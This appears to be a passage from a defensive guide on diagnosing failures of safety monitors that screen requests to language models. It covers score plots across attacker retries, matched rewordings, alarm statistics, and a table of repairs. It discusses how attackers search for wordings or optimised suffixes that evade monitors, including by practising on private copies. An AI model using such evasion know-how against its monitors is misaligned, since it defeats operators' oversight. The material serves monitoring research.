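- If they scatter around a constant average until one attempt happens to fall below the threshold, the attacker benefited from retries.
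- If the average keeps falling, the attacker is probably learning from the responses.

The plot should show the score of every attempt, because the lowest score so far falls with more attempts even when the attacker learns nothing. If random rewordings have normally distributed scores, the lowest of 20 is typically about 1.9 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 1,000 about 3.2. A fair control is a second plot with the same number of random rewordings.

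Scores can also fall because the request is losing its harmful content, so the same plot should show how harmful the answers are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked human ratings of harm and judges' scores during several attacks. The human ratings stayed largely level, and the judges' scores didn't rise consistently. The study examined judges that score answers, not monitors that score requests, but it shows that a search can run for many steps without making the answers more harmful.

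Plotting the attempts that reach the service reveals little about an attacker who has practised on a private copy of the monitor, because the operator sees only one low score. The score would look the same if an ordinary user had happened to write that message.

### Diagnosing a single miss

Operators often start with one harmful message that the monitor missed. They can have someone write 20 matched rewordings of it and run the monitor on them. If the monitor misses 15 of the 20, it handles this kind of message badly, and an attacker didn't need to search for a wording that gets past it. If it catches all 20, the original wording was unusual.

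An unusually worded request can still get past the monitor by accident. If the monitor misses 1% of ordinary wordings and 10,000 people each send one harmful request, about 100 will get through by luck. A series of refused attempts from the same account just before the success is evidence that the user was searching for a wording the monitor would miss.

Disagreement between monitors is also only partial evidence. Based on the alarm rates in the suffix experiment, an optimised suffix is about six times as likely to raise an alarm as a random one. If half of the messages with strange suffixes come from a search, about 86% of the alarms are caused by real attacks. If only one in 100 does, about 6% are. A single alarm therefore justifies examining the account but isn't enough to conclude that its owner attacked the monitor.

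### Choosing a response

The results of these tests point to different repairs.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| B is far above A, and a new threshold restores the old error rates | Set a separate threshold for that source |
| B is far above A, and another readout on the same activations helps | Change the readout |
| B is far above A, and refitting helps | Add harmful and harmless training data from that source |
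| C is far above B | Limit attempts and count alarms per account |
| D is far above C | Limit the feedback that users receive, and repeat the red teaming after every change |
| Other probes catch most of D | Add one of them as a second monitor that can raise its own alarms |
| Other probes miss most of D too | Add a different kind of monitor, such as a text classifier |

If the failure is a shift, the developer also needs to know which errors increased. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text classifiers that detect hijacked instructions, found that a change of subject can increase either misses or false alarms. One classifier missed many more attacks in text about code but raised few false alarms, so more harmful examples about code might help it. A simpler word-based classifier still caught attacks in code but flagged more harmless legal text, so it needs harmless legal examples or a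 higher threshold. A third classifier flagged 91.8% of harmless inputs that began with something resembling an official instruction. A monitor like that could have a very low miss rate in group B and still be unusable, so a developer should score harmless requests in the same format before ruling out a shift.

A new readout can also raise accuracy on one source and lower it on another. Fomin compared probes that read Llama-3.1-8B's activations at two different positions, each time leaving the test dataset out of training. When the position moved from the last token of the user's message to the last token before the reply, accuracy rose from 43% to 65% on HarmBench but fell from 71% to 29% on a collection of malicious emails. The developer should therefore repeat the test on the old sources before replacing a readout.

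When both causes matter, repairing the shift first usually makes sense. It helps against people who try only once, and it may remove the starting point that attackers rely on. The developer then needs to measure all four groups again, because the gain from a search may be larger or smaller once the monitor can handle the format. If D is already at 60%, an operator can limit attempts and feedback while the developers collect new training data for the repair.
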